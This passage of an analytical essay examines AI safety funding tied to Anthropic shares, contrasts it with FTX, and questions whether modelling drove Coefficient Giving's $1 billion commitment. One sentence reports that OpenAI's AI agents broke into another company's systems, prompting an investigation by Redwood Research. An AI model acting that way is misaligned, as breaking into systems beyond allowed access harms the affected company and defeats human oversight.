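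Older funders are also exposed to Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz was also an early investor, and KSL reported that he and Tuna had moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. Adding Anthropic's staff as donors therefore brings in more money, but it diversifies the funding less than the number of donors suggests.

The obvious comparison is with FTX, whose founders' wealth was also mostly on paper. But FTX's business turned out to rest on fraud, while Anthropic has real products and revenue. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the company's required pre-listing filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that Anthropic was profitable and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, though it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Once the restrictions on sales end, staff can sell their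 shares on a public market and move the proceeds into something safer. If the company collapsed, charities should be able to keep what they had already received. Kaufman told Transformer that donations of legitimately earned shares would not be clawed back, unlike some FTX grants.

Grantees could still suffer much as they did in 2022, by hiring staff in expectation of money that never arrives. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Stan used the example of Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and helped to investigate OpenAI after its AI agents broke into another company's systems.

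Money tied to AI companies has some advantages that FTX's money lacked. A boom in AI brings more danger but also more money to deal with it, while a crash caused by stalled technical progress would leave less danger to address. A crash without a slowdown in AI progress would be worse. Competition could wipe out profits while AI systems kept improving, or a serious accident could drive down share prices just when outside investigators were most needed. A reserve in assets unrelated to AI would be most useful in those cases.

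### What the modelling contributed

Coefficient Giving had a model before it made the $1 billion commitment: its staff described a simulation for global health in 2021. In July 2026 it cited modelling as part of its explanation, more than any funder had done for an AI budget. But it mentioned only a general result about smoothing, and left out the model's equations, the recommended spending rate and any number that had changed. The statement is stronger than a remark that research informed its thinking, but weaker than its 2021 and 2022 accounts, which gave spending rates.

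Coefficient Giving might have made the same decision without the model, since its expected assets had risen and its donors wanted to move faster. Anthropic's valuation grew 5.3-fold between its last funding round before the December commitment to GiveWell and its last one before July, while the commitment grew 5.7-fold. If Coefficient Giving had scaled the commitment in proportion to Anthropic's valuation, it would have reached about $920 million. Coefficient Giving did not name Anthropic, and the match is probably a coincidence, but it shows that rising assets could explain most of the increase without the model.

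Coefficient Giving based its increase on money that it and others did not yet have, and this fits the model better than it fits a simple rule. A foundation that spends a fixed share of its current assets would have waited for the money to arrive. Smoothing implies spending before then, though Kaufman had reached the same conclusion with an example that fits in a paragraph.

For AI safety, the best-known calculations of 2026 were forecasts, such as Ransohoff's estimate of how much the new donors would have and how fast they might spend it. A timing model would use such a forecast as an input to calculate how much everyone else should spend in the meantime. In July, Berger advised donors with cash to "try to spend faster". He justified this by the gaps their money could fill before the new donors arrived. 80,000 Hours described AI safety grantmakers as relying mostly on rules of thumb, gut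 feeling, conversations and past results, with rough calculations for smaller questions such as how many people will attend a conference.

A fall in AI share prices would test these explanations better than the boom did. If expected future funding shrank while Good Ventures still had plenty of money and wanted to spend it quickly, a funder following the smoothing model would raise its bar again, but one that had mainly deferred to its donors would keep it at 1,000x.
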